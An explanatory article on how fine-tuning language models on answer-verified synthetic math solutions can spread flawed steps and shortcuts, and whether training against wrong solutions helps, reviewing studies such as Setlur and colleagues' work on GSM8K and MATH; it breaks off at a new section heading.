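# Spurious correlations learned from correct synthetic solutions, and whether negative examples can unlearn them

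## What are positive examples, negative examples and spurious correlations?

Synthetic data is text that a language model wrote and that developers use to train a model. In mathematics it mostly consists of worked solutions. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right number, and those become training examples. Checking a number takes little compute, so developers can build large training sets without paying people to write solutions. But a solution can end in the right number and still contain a false statement, a pointless calculation or a verbal tic, and training on it makes the model more likely to repeat these flaws.

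A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two things that have no causal link. They occur together by coincidence, or because some outside factor produces both. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the example of neural networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Such a cue can fail on scans from elsewhere. In a set of worked solutions, a *spurious feature* is anything that goes with success in the data without causing it, and that may stop predicting success elsewhere. Researchers have asked whether training can remove such features by using the attempts that were discarded for their wrong answers. The answer depends on where the solutions come from and how the training uses them.

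### How a model's solutions become training data

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) built a typical pipeline from two existing collections of problems, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, contains about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. MATH is considerably harder. Setlur and colleagues gave a strong model (GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro) a random problem and asked for a similar new one with a single number as its answer. They told the model that the answer had to make sense, so an amount of money had to be positive and a number of people had to be whole. The model then wrote a step-by-step solution. The researchers removed duplicates and badly formatted text but otherwise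 assumed that its answers were right.

Next they fine-tuned smaller, seven-billion-parameter models on these problems and solutions. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Each fine-tuned model then attempted each of the same problems 100 times, with enough randomness in its choice of words that the attempts differed. Finally, a program called an *outcome verifier* scored each attempt. It extracts the final answer, compares it with the strong model's answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Attempts that score 1 are called *positive solutions*, and those that score 0 are called *negative solutions*.

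One positive solution that Setlur and colleagues print answers a problem from GSM8K. Betty has half the money she needs for a 100-dollar wallet. Her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The problem is third in the copy of GSM8K on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In the human-written solution listed with it, Betty has 50 dollars and her grandparents give her 30, so she still needs 100 − 50 − 30 − 15 = 5 dollars. Because a person wrote the problem, a strong model didn't have to invent it, but the solutions are sampled and sorted in the same way.

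The fine-tuned model's solution first correctly calculates that the grandparents gave 30 dollars, so Betty received 45 in all. It then gives the total amount of money Betty needs as 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. The next sentence gives the total as 100 / 2 = 50, and the one after that subtracts 45 from 50 to get the answer, 5.

The claim about 200 dollars is false, and the next sentence contradicts it. But no later step uses the 200, so the final answer is correct and the verifier returns a 1.

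### What a correct answer leaves open

"Positive" therefore describes the answer, not the reasoning. The wallet solution is a *flawed positive*, a positive solution with at least one wrong step. "Negative" also describes only the answer. Suppose another attempt doubles 15 to get the grandparents' 30 dollars, halves 100 to get 50, and then subtracts only the 30, forgetting the parents' money, to reach 20. Two of its three steps are correct, but it gets a 0, the same as a solution with no correct steps.

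Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Self-Explore* (2024) is optimistic, arguing that when the answer could be any of a great many numbers, a correct one strongly indicates error-free reasoning. That is a good argument against lucky guesses, but it doesn't cover the wallet solution, where the model did not guess and the bad step had no effect on the result. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such cases "outcome irrelevance" in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value. They also describe "miracle steps", where a muddled derivation jumps to the correct result without justification. When they made the model answer problems where it had produced miracle steps, this time without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely outputs 83%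 of the time, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions with correct answers. They suspect that the model remembers the answer from earlier training, though their evidence is a correlation.

The measured share of flawed positives depends on how the reasoning is judged. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found it flawed in 44% to 63% of their correct answers on GSM8K. Those figures come from one scoring method and one cut-off, so the true share could be much lower. Stronger models also produce flawed positives, but less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which a small model's correct answers all relied on unsound reasoning, and found bad reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers. Because they selected problems that tend to produce flawed positives, the rate on ordinary problems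 is presumably lower.

### Training on positive solutions

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a problem x and an example solution y made of T tokens, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

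where π is the probability that the model gives to token t after the problem and all earlier tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. Training adjusts the model so that the sum shrinks, which means that every token in the example becomes more probable in its place. The sum has no term for truth. The tokens of "100 × 2 = 200" enter it on the same footing as those of "50 − 45 = 5".

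*Rejection fine-tuning* (RFT) applies the same loss to a model's own correct attempts. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from an SFT model, rejected those with a wrong final answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these solutions and the human-written ones. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled samples from several models. More recently, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) applies RFT to geometry problems and reports large gains.

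The wallet solution would pass both of the filters that Yuan and colleagues used, because its answer is correct and so is its arithmetic (100 × 2 = 200). The error is in the words around the equation. Their rule for removing near-duplicates would also make the solution more likely to be kept, because the unnecessary equation makes its list of equations differ from a clean solution's, so it would count as a new way of solving the problem. Setlur and colleagues, who kept at most four correct solutions per problem, also selected for variety.

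### Training on pairs, and two opposite uses of a wrong solution

SFT and RFT throw negative solutions away. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind. In mathematics the outcome verifier can take the place of the human judge, with a positive solution y⁺ as the preferred answer and a negative solution y⁻ as the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

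$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before the training, so each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of a solution. The constant β scales the difference between the two logarithms, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions equal 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the positive solution about 7 times as probable and the negative one about one-twentieth as probable. The logarithms change by +2 and −3, so with β at 0.1 the scaled difference is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. (Setlur and colleagues print the formula without the minus log. Minimising that version would favour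 the wrong solution, so the omission is presumably a slip.) The loss depends only on the difference, so the positive solution becomes more probable relative to the negative one, but not necessarily more probable than it was before training.

Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with a stronger push on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. *Penalising* a negative solution means lowering its probability in this way. *Imitating* it means training on it with the SFT loss as if it were correct, which raises its probability. The two updates differ only in sign and a weighting factor.

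Imitating the attempt that forgot the parents' 15 dollars makes the model more likely to double 15 and halve 100, which are both correct steps, but also more likely to leave out the parents' money. Penalising the attempt makes the omission less likely, but also makes the two correct steps less likely. Setlur and colleagues ruled out imitation for their purpose because it would train the model to produce more errors. They got their results from a variant called per-step DPO, which cuts the rejected solution off at the step where it goes wrong. Imitation makes a particular text more likely, while a penalty makes one less likely and leaves open what the model will write instead. A report that wrong solutions "helped" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out whether they were imitated or penalised.

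### Three kinds of spurious feature

The 200-dollar claim is a *spurious step*, a wrong or irrelevant piece of reasoning inside a solution. A reader who knows the subject can point to the exact step. It also stands out when Setlur and colleagues estimate how much each step changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

A surface habit is harder to identify because no single instance of it is a mistake. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately created pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems in which the correct solution always contained the word "the", "number" or "in" and the rejected solution never did. They varied the share of such pairs in the training data from 10% to 90%. A model could lower its loss on those pairs by favouring the words and ignoring the arithmetic. A model can learn to favour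 a particular layout or length in the same way.

Some features are shared by every solution in a dataset. For example, the solutions might all be written in the voice of a brisk tutor who never expresses doubt. A model trained on them may learn the persona along with the mathematics, and then sound just as certain about a medical question. Comparing the solutions with each other would not reveal this trait, because they all share it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) document similar real cases in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble training data from chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, but a chunk can also contain incidental patterns. Some of the models in the study rejected true facts when the question came in a particular format.

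### Measuring success: pass@k and out-of-domain tests

Experiments on all of this mostly report accuracy, and two qualifications of that word recur. The first is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. Draw n solutions to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

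$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that k solutions, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With 2 correct solutions out of 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is already 0.78. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

A high pass@k shows that a model can reach the right answer, though perhaps rarely. Flawed positives can easily inflate it, because one lucky attempt in hundreds is enough. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH for a model with 62 billion parameters. The researchers read problems that the model had passed with only one correct answer, and judged the reasoning unsound in about 30% of them. They estimated that pass@256 would be above 68% without such cases.

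The other qualification concerns where the test problems come from. A test is *out-of-domain* when its problems are of a kind that the fine-tuning data did not cover, such as chemistry questions for a model fine-tuned on shopping sums. The GSM8K test set is in-domain for a model fine-tuned on GSM8K because it contains new problems of the same type. An in-domain test can fail to reveal a spurious feature, because whatever made the feature correlate with success in the training data is often present in the test data too. In a simple example from Shuieh and colleagues, every correct answer in the training set lies between 1 and 5. A model may learn to guess within that range, and only problems with larger answers will reveal this.

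## How can copying correct solutions teach a shortcut?

Fine-tuning on the wallet solution reinforces its false 200-dollar claim along with the useful steps. Repeating the claim might do little harm by itself, because a model that adds a pointless sentence can still reach the correct answer of 5 dollars. The bigger risk is that the valid steps after that sentence come to depend on it.

### How a useless step becomes a cue

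During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a kept solution from everything before it, including false claims. Training therefore raises the probability of "100 / 2 = 50" in a context that contains the 200. To help predict the halving, the model could use the statement that Betty has half the money, which is why halving is right, or the doubling in the solution's previous sentence, which is irrelevant. The loss falls whichever one it uses. Setlur and colleagues argue that the model is likely to learn the wrong connection, at least in part.

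A single solution with a useless step is unlikely to teach the shortcut. If many other solutions halve a price without doubling it first, the problem statement predicts the halving better than the doubling does, and the model learns to rely on it. The false connection grows strong when the doubling regularly comes before the halving. The model may then write the doubling sentence whenever a halving is due, and if a later step uses the doubled figure, the answer will be wrong.

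Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, call this kind of error *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains it with two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human. The first network sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Because the light and braking occur together in the recordings, the first network learns to brake only when the light is on. This fails when the network drives the car, because the light stays off until the car brakes. The second network has less information but drives well, because it has to rely on the road. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as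 the hidden common cause, since it makes the driver brake and also turns the light on.

The two cars are only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted unseen expert moves better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving simulator experiment in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better but had nearly twice as many collisions, though the counts varied widely. Testing on unseen recordings of the same expert doesn't reveal the error, because the cue still predicts the expert's actions there.

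A language model's input always includes its own past actions, because they are the text it has written so far. One cannot simply mask them like a dashboard, because in mathematics the earlier steps are usually the real reason for the later ones. The driving analogy is also loose because the human driver was not reacting to the brake light, whereas the model that wrote the wallet solution had the 200-dollar sentence in its input when it produced the next one, and may well have been influenced by it. A model that copies this dependence imitates the writer accurately but gets the mathematical reason for the step wrong.

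### What filtering by the final answer does

Setlur and colleagues say that training on positive solutions can amplify spurious steps. Whether the filter itself does so depends on how a step affects success on the training problems. The numbers below are made up to illustrate this. Suppose that a share p of a model's samples contains a certain step, that samples with the step succeed at rate a and those without it at rate b, and that the developer keeps every correct sample. The step's share among the kept solutions is then

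$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose p, the share of samples that contain the step, is 30%. If samples with the step are correct 40% of the time and samples without it 80% of the time, then out of 100 samples, 12 are correct with the step and 56 are correct without it. Keeping only the correct samples lowers the step's share to 12/68, or about 18%. If the success rates are instead 90% with the step and 60% without it, 27 of the 69 correct samples contain the step, and its share rises to about 39%.

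| Success with the step | Success without it | Share in the samples | Share kept, round 1 | Share kept, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 30% | 39% | 49% |

The last column assumes that the fine-tuned model writes the step exactly as often as it appears in the training data, and that the success rates stay the same. In practice, a trained model can write the step more or less often than that. Mixing in human-written solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, would make any change smaller.

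A bad step can help on the training problems if they are too much alike. For example, if every training problem about a discount asks for the final price, a model that always subtracts the discount without checking the question avoids a choice it sometimes gets wrong. When a new problem asks how much the customer saved, the same habit produces a wrong answer. Suppose the model's probability of solving such new problems is 0.3 with the bad step and 0.6 without it. Over the two rounds in the table's last row, accuracy rises from 69% to 75% on the training problems but falls from 51% to 45% on the new ones. A developer who tests only on problems like those in training would see accuracy rise steadily.

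The filter makes steps that hurt on the training problems rarer, and it keeps or spreads steps that hurt only on other problems. It amplifies only the steps that raise success in training. Setlur and colleagues describe steps of this sort, which lead to the right answer on some training problems and to wrong answers on others. Their wallet example seems different, because they estimate that the 200-dollar sentence has a low value for reaching the answer. This suggests that the filter would slowly make such sentences rarer. A habit like subtracting every discount would get a high value from the same estimate, as long as the estimate uses the training problems.

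A step can even become more common among correct solutions without affecting success. Suppose a model generates 100 solutions each for an easy problem, where 90% are correct, and a hard one, where 30% are. Half of the easy problem's solutions and a tenth of the hard problem's contain the step, which makes no difference to the result in either case. The step appears in 60 of all 200 solutions (30%), but in 48 of the 120 correct ones (40%), because both the step and success are more common on the easy problem. The developer could remove this effect by keeping the same number of correct solutions for each problem, chosen at random.

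### Choosing the most varied solutions

In practice, developers often pick solutions for variety instead. Yuan and colleagues sampled a LLaMA-7B model 100 times on each GSM8K problem and got about 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about 5 with different lists of equations. If developers keep one solution per list, a calculation that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared forty times.

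This can undo the filter's benefit. In the table's first row, 12 correct samples contained the harmful step and 56 did not. If the 12 happen to use two different lists of equations and the 56 use three, then keeping one solution per list gives the step a share of 40%, more than it had before any filtering. Errors also readily produce new equations. Yuan and colleagues' examples of varied reasoning include three solutions to a problem about a German class with 8 students. Eight more people become interested, a fourth of the newcomers drop out, and two others leave, so 12 remain at that point. One solution takes a fourth of all 16, forgets the two who left, and also gets 12. Another gets 10 at that point, later overlooks two more departures, and then adds 10 students for no reason, which restores the correct total. Both pass as new ways to solve the problem. Three solutions can't show how common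 this is, but they show that errors which cancel out can survive the selection.

When two solutions share a list of equations, the selection rule favours the one whose wording differs more from the other kept solutions, measured by edit distance (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another). This also gives odd phrasing an advantage. Setlur and colleagues measured variety by edit distance too. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) also selects for variety, choosing 3 of 16 solutions per problem with a new measure of how much their reasoning differs.

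However, Yuan and colleagues got higher accuracy on GSM8K for three of four models after removing near-duplicates from the correct samples, even though this cut the training set from about 400,000 examples to 47,000. LLaMA-13B, for instance, reached 49.1% instead of 46.9%. Variety evidently helped more than odd solutions hurt. But the GSM8K test is in-domain, so it could miss shortcuts that lower accuracy on other kinds of problems.

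### Memorising tokens that are hard to predict

A model can also learn a shortcut from a solution with no errors. Every token has the same weight in the loss, but SFT raises the example token's score, before scores are converted to probabilities, in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 gets a push of 0.9. SFT does this regardless of why a token is improbable. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a token may be improbable because it carries something new and useful, or because it is an arbitrary or mistaken choice where the model already had a good alternative.

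If the model can work out the method behind an improbable token, it may learn the method. If it can't, it can still reduce the loss by memorising the solution. The names and numbers in a problem identify it, so the model can learn that a question about Betty and a wallet goes with a particular sequence of sentences. This cue predicts the training solution perfectly but doesn't help with new problems. Setlur and colleagues demonstrate such memorisation in a small path-finding task.

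In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) observed this on real problems. They fine-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH and repeatedly checked whether the models answered the training problems correctly and how closely they copied the example solutions. On some problems, a model found correct solutions of its own before copying the example. On others, it went straight from wrong answers to copying. By the end of training, it could answer nearly all the problems correctly. The researchers then made it start its solution with "First" or "We know that", harmless openings that the example did not use. Accuracy dropped, and it dropped much further on problems that the model had rarely solved before it copied the example.

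A model's best accuracy on the training problems before it copied their solutions also predicted its accuracy on new problems, explaining 88% to 97% of the variation across training runs. Kang and colleagues chose the cut-off for "copying" that gave the best prediction, which inflates these figures somewhat, but a cut-off chosen on one to three runs also predicted accuracy well on the rest.

A more direct test is to leave out the improbable tokens. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, ignored every token that the model gave a probability below 0.2. DeepSeekMath-7B then averaged 18.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 11.1% after ordinary SFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplied each token's loss by its probability, which also reduces the influence of improbable tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% before fine-tuning,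 23.6% after ordinary SFT and 37.2% after SFT with this change. Ordinary SFT lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, from 6.7% to 2.5%.

These gains show that improbable tokens can do harm, but not that the harm comes from memorisation. The gains also depend on what the model already knows, because a model that knows little about a task has to learn mostly from improbable tokens. In puzzles where words appear as large letters built from keyboard characters, the base models gave the correct tokens an average probability of only about 0.01. Ordinary SFT took Qwen2.5-7B to 35.2% exact answers on these puzzles, while a loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens left it at zero.

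### Why a model's own solutions are easier to fit

Setlur and colleagues measured how probable different solutions were under a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. Solutions from the model's own fine-tuned version were more probable than those from GPT-4 and Gemini. Brief fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so the fine-tuned version mostly uses words and steps that the pretrained model would have chosen anyway, which leaves less to memorise. Training on these solutions also gave an accuracy more than one percentage point higher, even when both sets had the same problems and one solution per problem. This result is consistent with, but does not prove, the idea that having less to memorise helps, since the two sets may also differ in other ways, such as length or simplicity.

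Training a model on its own samples doesn't help much if it has already memorised the problems. Yuan and colleagues found that LLaMA-33B, after fine-tuning on the human-written solutions, answered the training problems correctly in almost 89 of 100 attempts but produced fewer than 3 different lists of equations per problem. RFT on these samples barely changed its accuracy, which was 54.6% before and 54.5% after. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

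A model's own mistakes are also easy to fit, since training on them requires little change, and no outside example contradicts them. Solutions from a stronger model avoid some of these mistakes but pass on that model's habits. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, copied its frequent switching between approaches, which may have kept Qwen3-8B from reaching correct answers.

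What a model learns from unfamiliar solutions depends partly on its ability and on how long it trains. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), stronger models learned useful procedures such as backtracking even from a toy arithmetic game, while weaker ones copied the solutions' wordiness. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell early in training and later recovered, so a short run can make a difficult set of solutions look worse than it is.

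## What evidence shows that correct solutions spread shortcuts?

The claim that fine-tuning on correct solutions amplifies spurious steps comes mainly from Setlur and colleagues, who studied how accuracy grows with the amount of synthetic data. In most of their experiments with correct solutions, more data helped. The evidence for shortcuts comes from two experiments in which training on correct solutions stopped helping or did harm.

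### How accuracy grows with more problems

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B, on training sets of increasing size. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the problems and solutions in a ratio of five to one. With D synthetic problems in the training set, the share of test problems that a model got wrong fell approximately as

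$$\text{error} \propto D^{-0.15} \;\text{(GSM8K)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto D^{-0.05} \;\text{(MATH)}$$

Doubling the number of problems therefore multiplies the error by about 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.97 on MATH. After one doubling, a model that got 40% of the test problems wrong would get 36% wrong on GSM8K and almost 39% on MATH. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 100 times as many problems on GSM8K and a million times as many on MATH.

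Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) of DeepSeek-Math-7B on the models' own solutions beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the strong models' solutions at every dataset size, and did about as well as SFT on twice as many problems. RFT used up to four solutions per problem, but this explains only part of the gain, since RFT kept an advantage with just one. The benefit of training on these solutions therefore outweighed the harm from any flaws in them.

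### More solutions to the same problems

Setlur and colleagues then fixed the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased only the number of correct solutions, from 10,000 to 50,000. They dropped the limit of four per problem and kept sampling until each set was full. Beyond a certain size, the extra solutions no longer lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B's error on MATH, and on GSM8K they raised it. At best, adding solutions again reduced error to about the same level as SFT on twice as many problems.

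Setlur and colleagues blame bad steps that the outcome verifier let into the training set. But sampling more solutions doesn't by itself increase the *share* of bad ones. If a fifth of a model's correct solutions are flawed, then about a fifth are flawed whether the set has 10,000 solutions or 50,000. The explanation needs a further assumption, perhaps that the first few solutions to a problem teach the model nearly everything it can learn from that problem, while a false connection grows stronger with every repetition. That is plausible, but they report no count of the flawed solutions in each set, and no run in which they removed the flawed ones and the error kept falling.

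### Inserting bad steps on purpose

The researchers tested their explanation by deliberately adding bad steps to correct solutions. To find these steps, they sampled several continuations from each step of the SFT model's wrong solutions and picked the steps that most often led to a wrong answer. They inserted these at random points in correct solutions to the same problems. The altered solutions still ended in the right number, so they would pass the outcome verifier.

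One altered solution is for a problem in which Carl takes 12 marbles out of a jar, loses half of them, takes out 10 more and gets 25 from his mother. The solution correctly calculates that he has 16 marbles before his mother gives him any. It then adds 12 to get 28, labeled as the number of marbles left in the jar. The next step adds 25 to the 16, without using the 28, and reaches the correct answer, 41.

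A model trained on such solutions had a higher test error than the SFT model that had written them. Without the inserted steps, RFT gives the lower error of the two. In samples that the researchers read, the new model also often wrote more steps of the inserted kind. (Further training against wrong solutions recovered more than 6 percentage points.)

This is direct evidence that a training set in which every answer is correct can make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about the bad steps that occur naturally in correct solutions, because the researchers added back steps that usually lead to failure, which the answer filter makes rarer, and placed them at random. A step that a model writes itself usually has some connection to the text around it.

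The experiment also doesn't show how the harm arose. Setlur and colleagues attribute it to causal confusion, in which the model learns to depend on bad steps to produce the valid ones that follow. But the error would also rise if the model copied the bad steps and sometimes failed to recover from them. One could distinguish these explanations by deleting a bad step from a half-finished solution and checking whether the model becomes less likely to write the valid step that followed, but the study reports no such test.

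### Other explanations for the plateau

When the number of problems is fixed, adding solutions makes the model train on each problem more often. In the largest set, the 8,000 problems averaged about six solutions each. The model might therefore have memorised the problems and their answers, and this might have raised the error even if every step had been sound.

In experiments, training repeatedly on the same solutions helped or harmed, depending on the model and the amount of repetition. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the number of training updates constant and varied how often a model saw each solution. The model Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on hard reasoning tests after 128 passes over 400 long solutions than after one pass over 51,200. Much of the benefit came from learning to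 finish answers within the length limit, which the model did 24% of the time after single passes and about 89% of the time after 32 passes. The smaller Qwen3-4B did best with 8 passes, at 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% with 128.

The quality of the solutions mattered too. Quadrupling the training on solutions from a model with 0.6 billion parameters lowered the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 54.0% to 49.5%, but with solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters, it raised that share from 55.0% to 66.6%. This fits the idea that the flaws in poor solutions accumulate. However, Kopiczko and colleagues apparently left solutions with wrong answers in these sets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flaws in correct solutions.

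In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) separated the effect of repeating problems from the effect of repeating solution texts. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to competition problems in three runs, with the same number of updates each. The first run used 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second used 4,480 different solutions once. The third repeated the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution nearly every time. At the end of training, all three models solved about 95% of the test problems.

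Sheikh then trained them further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The version trained repeatedly on the same texts fell to 86.0% accuracy, and to 59.3% with three times the learning rate. The other two stayed at about 95% at both learning rates. A few more updates of reasoning training restored almost all of the lost accuracy, so the model had not lost the ability to solve the problems.

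These results are evidence against the idea that repeating problems in training is harmful in itself. The version trained on fresh solutions had about eight per problem, more than the average in the largest set of Setlur and colleagues, and its performance did not drop. But the base model already solved 94.7% of the test problems before this training, so it had almost nothing left to learn from the extra solutions. The results also show that a test at the end of training can miss damage that appears only after further training.

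A loss of variety is another possible cause of the plateau. Once Setlur and colleagues dropped their limit of four varied solutions, many of the added solutions were probably near-copies, like most of the correct samples that Yuan and colleagues collected. That would explain why the error stopped falling, but it explains less well why the error rose on GSM8K. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, the gains from a training set of 300 solutions peaked at three solutions per problem and then declined. But each solution added for one problem in that set replaced a solution to another, whereas Setlur and colleagues kept all their problems.

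The larger datasets may also have contained a greater share of easy problems. This would happen if the researchers filled them with whatever correct solutions they sampled, and their description of the sampling doesn't rule that out.

### Training on one's own solutions round after round

If correct solutions spread bad steps, the effect should build up when a model repeatedly trains on new solutions it has written. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three open models this way. In each round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the latest version of the model on them. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Llama-2-7B rose from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K.

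In a closer study of Mistral-7B, the model's solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over successive rounds of training. The trained model solved some test problems that its first fine-tuned version had missed, but the first version could solve nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

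Mistral-7B also got worse at the algebra problems in MATH while training on GSM8K. A shortcut would produce this pattern, since a habit that works on arithmetic word problems can fail on equations. But a loss of variety could produce it too, and Wu, Li and Liu favour that explanation. They didn't examine the steps in the solutions, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

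*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing naturally occurring flaws. Over five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking generated eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem and was trained on a selection of them. One selection rule required only a correct answer. A stricter rule also used a program to check each solution for arithmetic errors, quantities that changed without explanation, and impossible values such as a negative number of people. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

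| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, round 3 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, start | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Those with the most common answer | 80.5 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Those with the correct answer | 80.5 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 45.5 | 46.2 |
| Those with the correct answer and checked steps | 80.5 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 45.5 | 51.2 |

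Accuracy stopped rising after the third round with the answer check alone but kept rising with the step check, which put the model about 5 points ahead on both tests after five rounds. Nobody had inserted bad steps, so this supports the view that natural flaws in correct solutions limit a model's accuracy. The decline from 86.6% to 85.8% isn't evidence of harm, because Zhang found that repeated evaluations of the same model can differ by 1 to 2 points.

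However, the step check changed more than the number of flaws. In the first round, it cut the training set from 46,836 solutions to 30,983, and Zhang didn't try removing the same number of correct solutions at random. The model's solutions also stayed more varied under the stricter rule. The evaluation allowed at most 2,048 tokens per answer, which is not much for a model that reasons at length. If the program tended to reject long solutions, the model may have improved partly by learning to finish within the limit.

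Keeping the most common answer, right or wrong, scored higher on MATH-500 than keeping the correct answer (48.0% against 46.2%). This is another reason for caution, because differences of a couple of points can evidently arise without any improvement in the quality of the steps.

The program would probably also accept the wallet solution with its false 200-dollar total. Its equations are all correct, and the two contradictory totals are in neighbouring sentences, where the program allows a quantity to change. So the gains in Zhang's experiment came from removing solutions with faulty arithmetic or inconsistent numbers, and they provide little evidence about irrelevant steps.

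### Whether the harm carries over to other tasks

Setlur and colleagues tested their models only on GSM8K and MATH, the datasets on which they had based their synthetic problems, and left transfer to other tasks for future work. These in-domain tests could have underestimated the harm from training on correct solutions.

The MATH results from Wu, Li and Liu and from Zhang fill part of this gap, but they conflict. Repeated training on correct GSM8K solutions made Mistral-7B worse at algebra but Qwen3-4B-Thinking slightly better on MATH-500. Both tests also cover only mathematics. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) tests other kinds of reasoning and finds that fine-tuning on mathematics solutions alone helps with other mathematics but does little for reasoning in general. The models may have learned shortcuts, but they could just as well have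 learned sound methods that are useful only in mathematics.

### A habit that spreads through correct solutions

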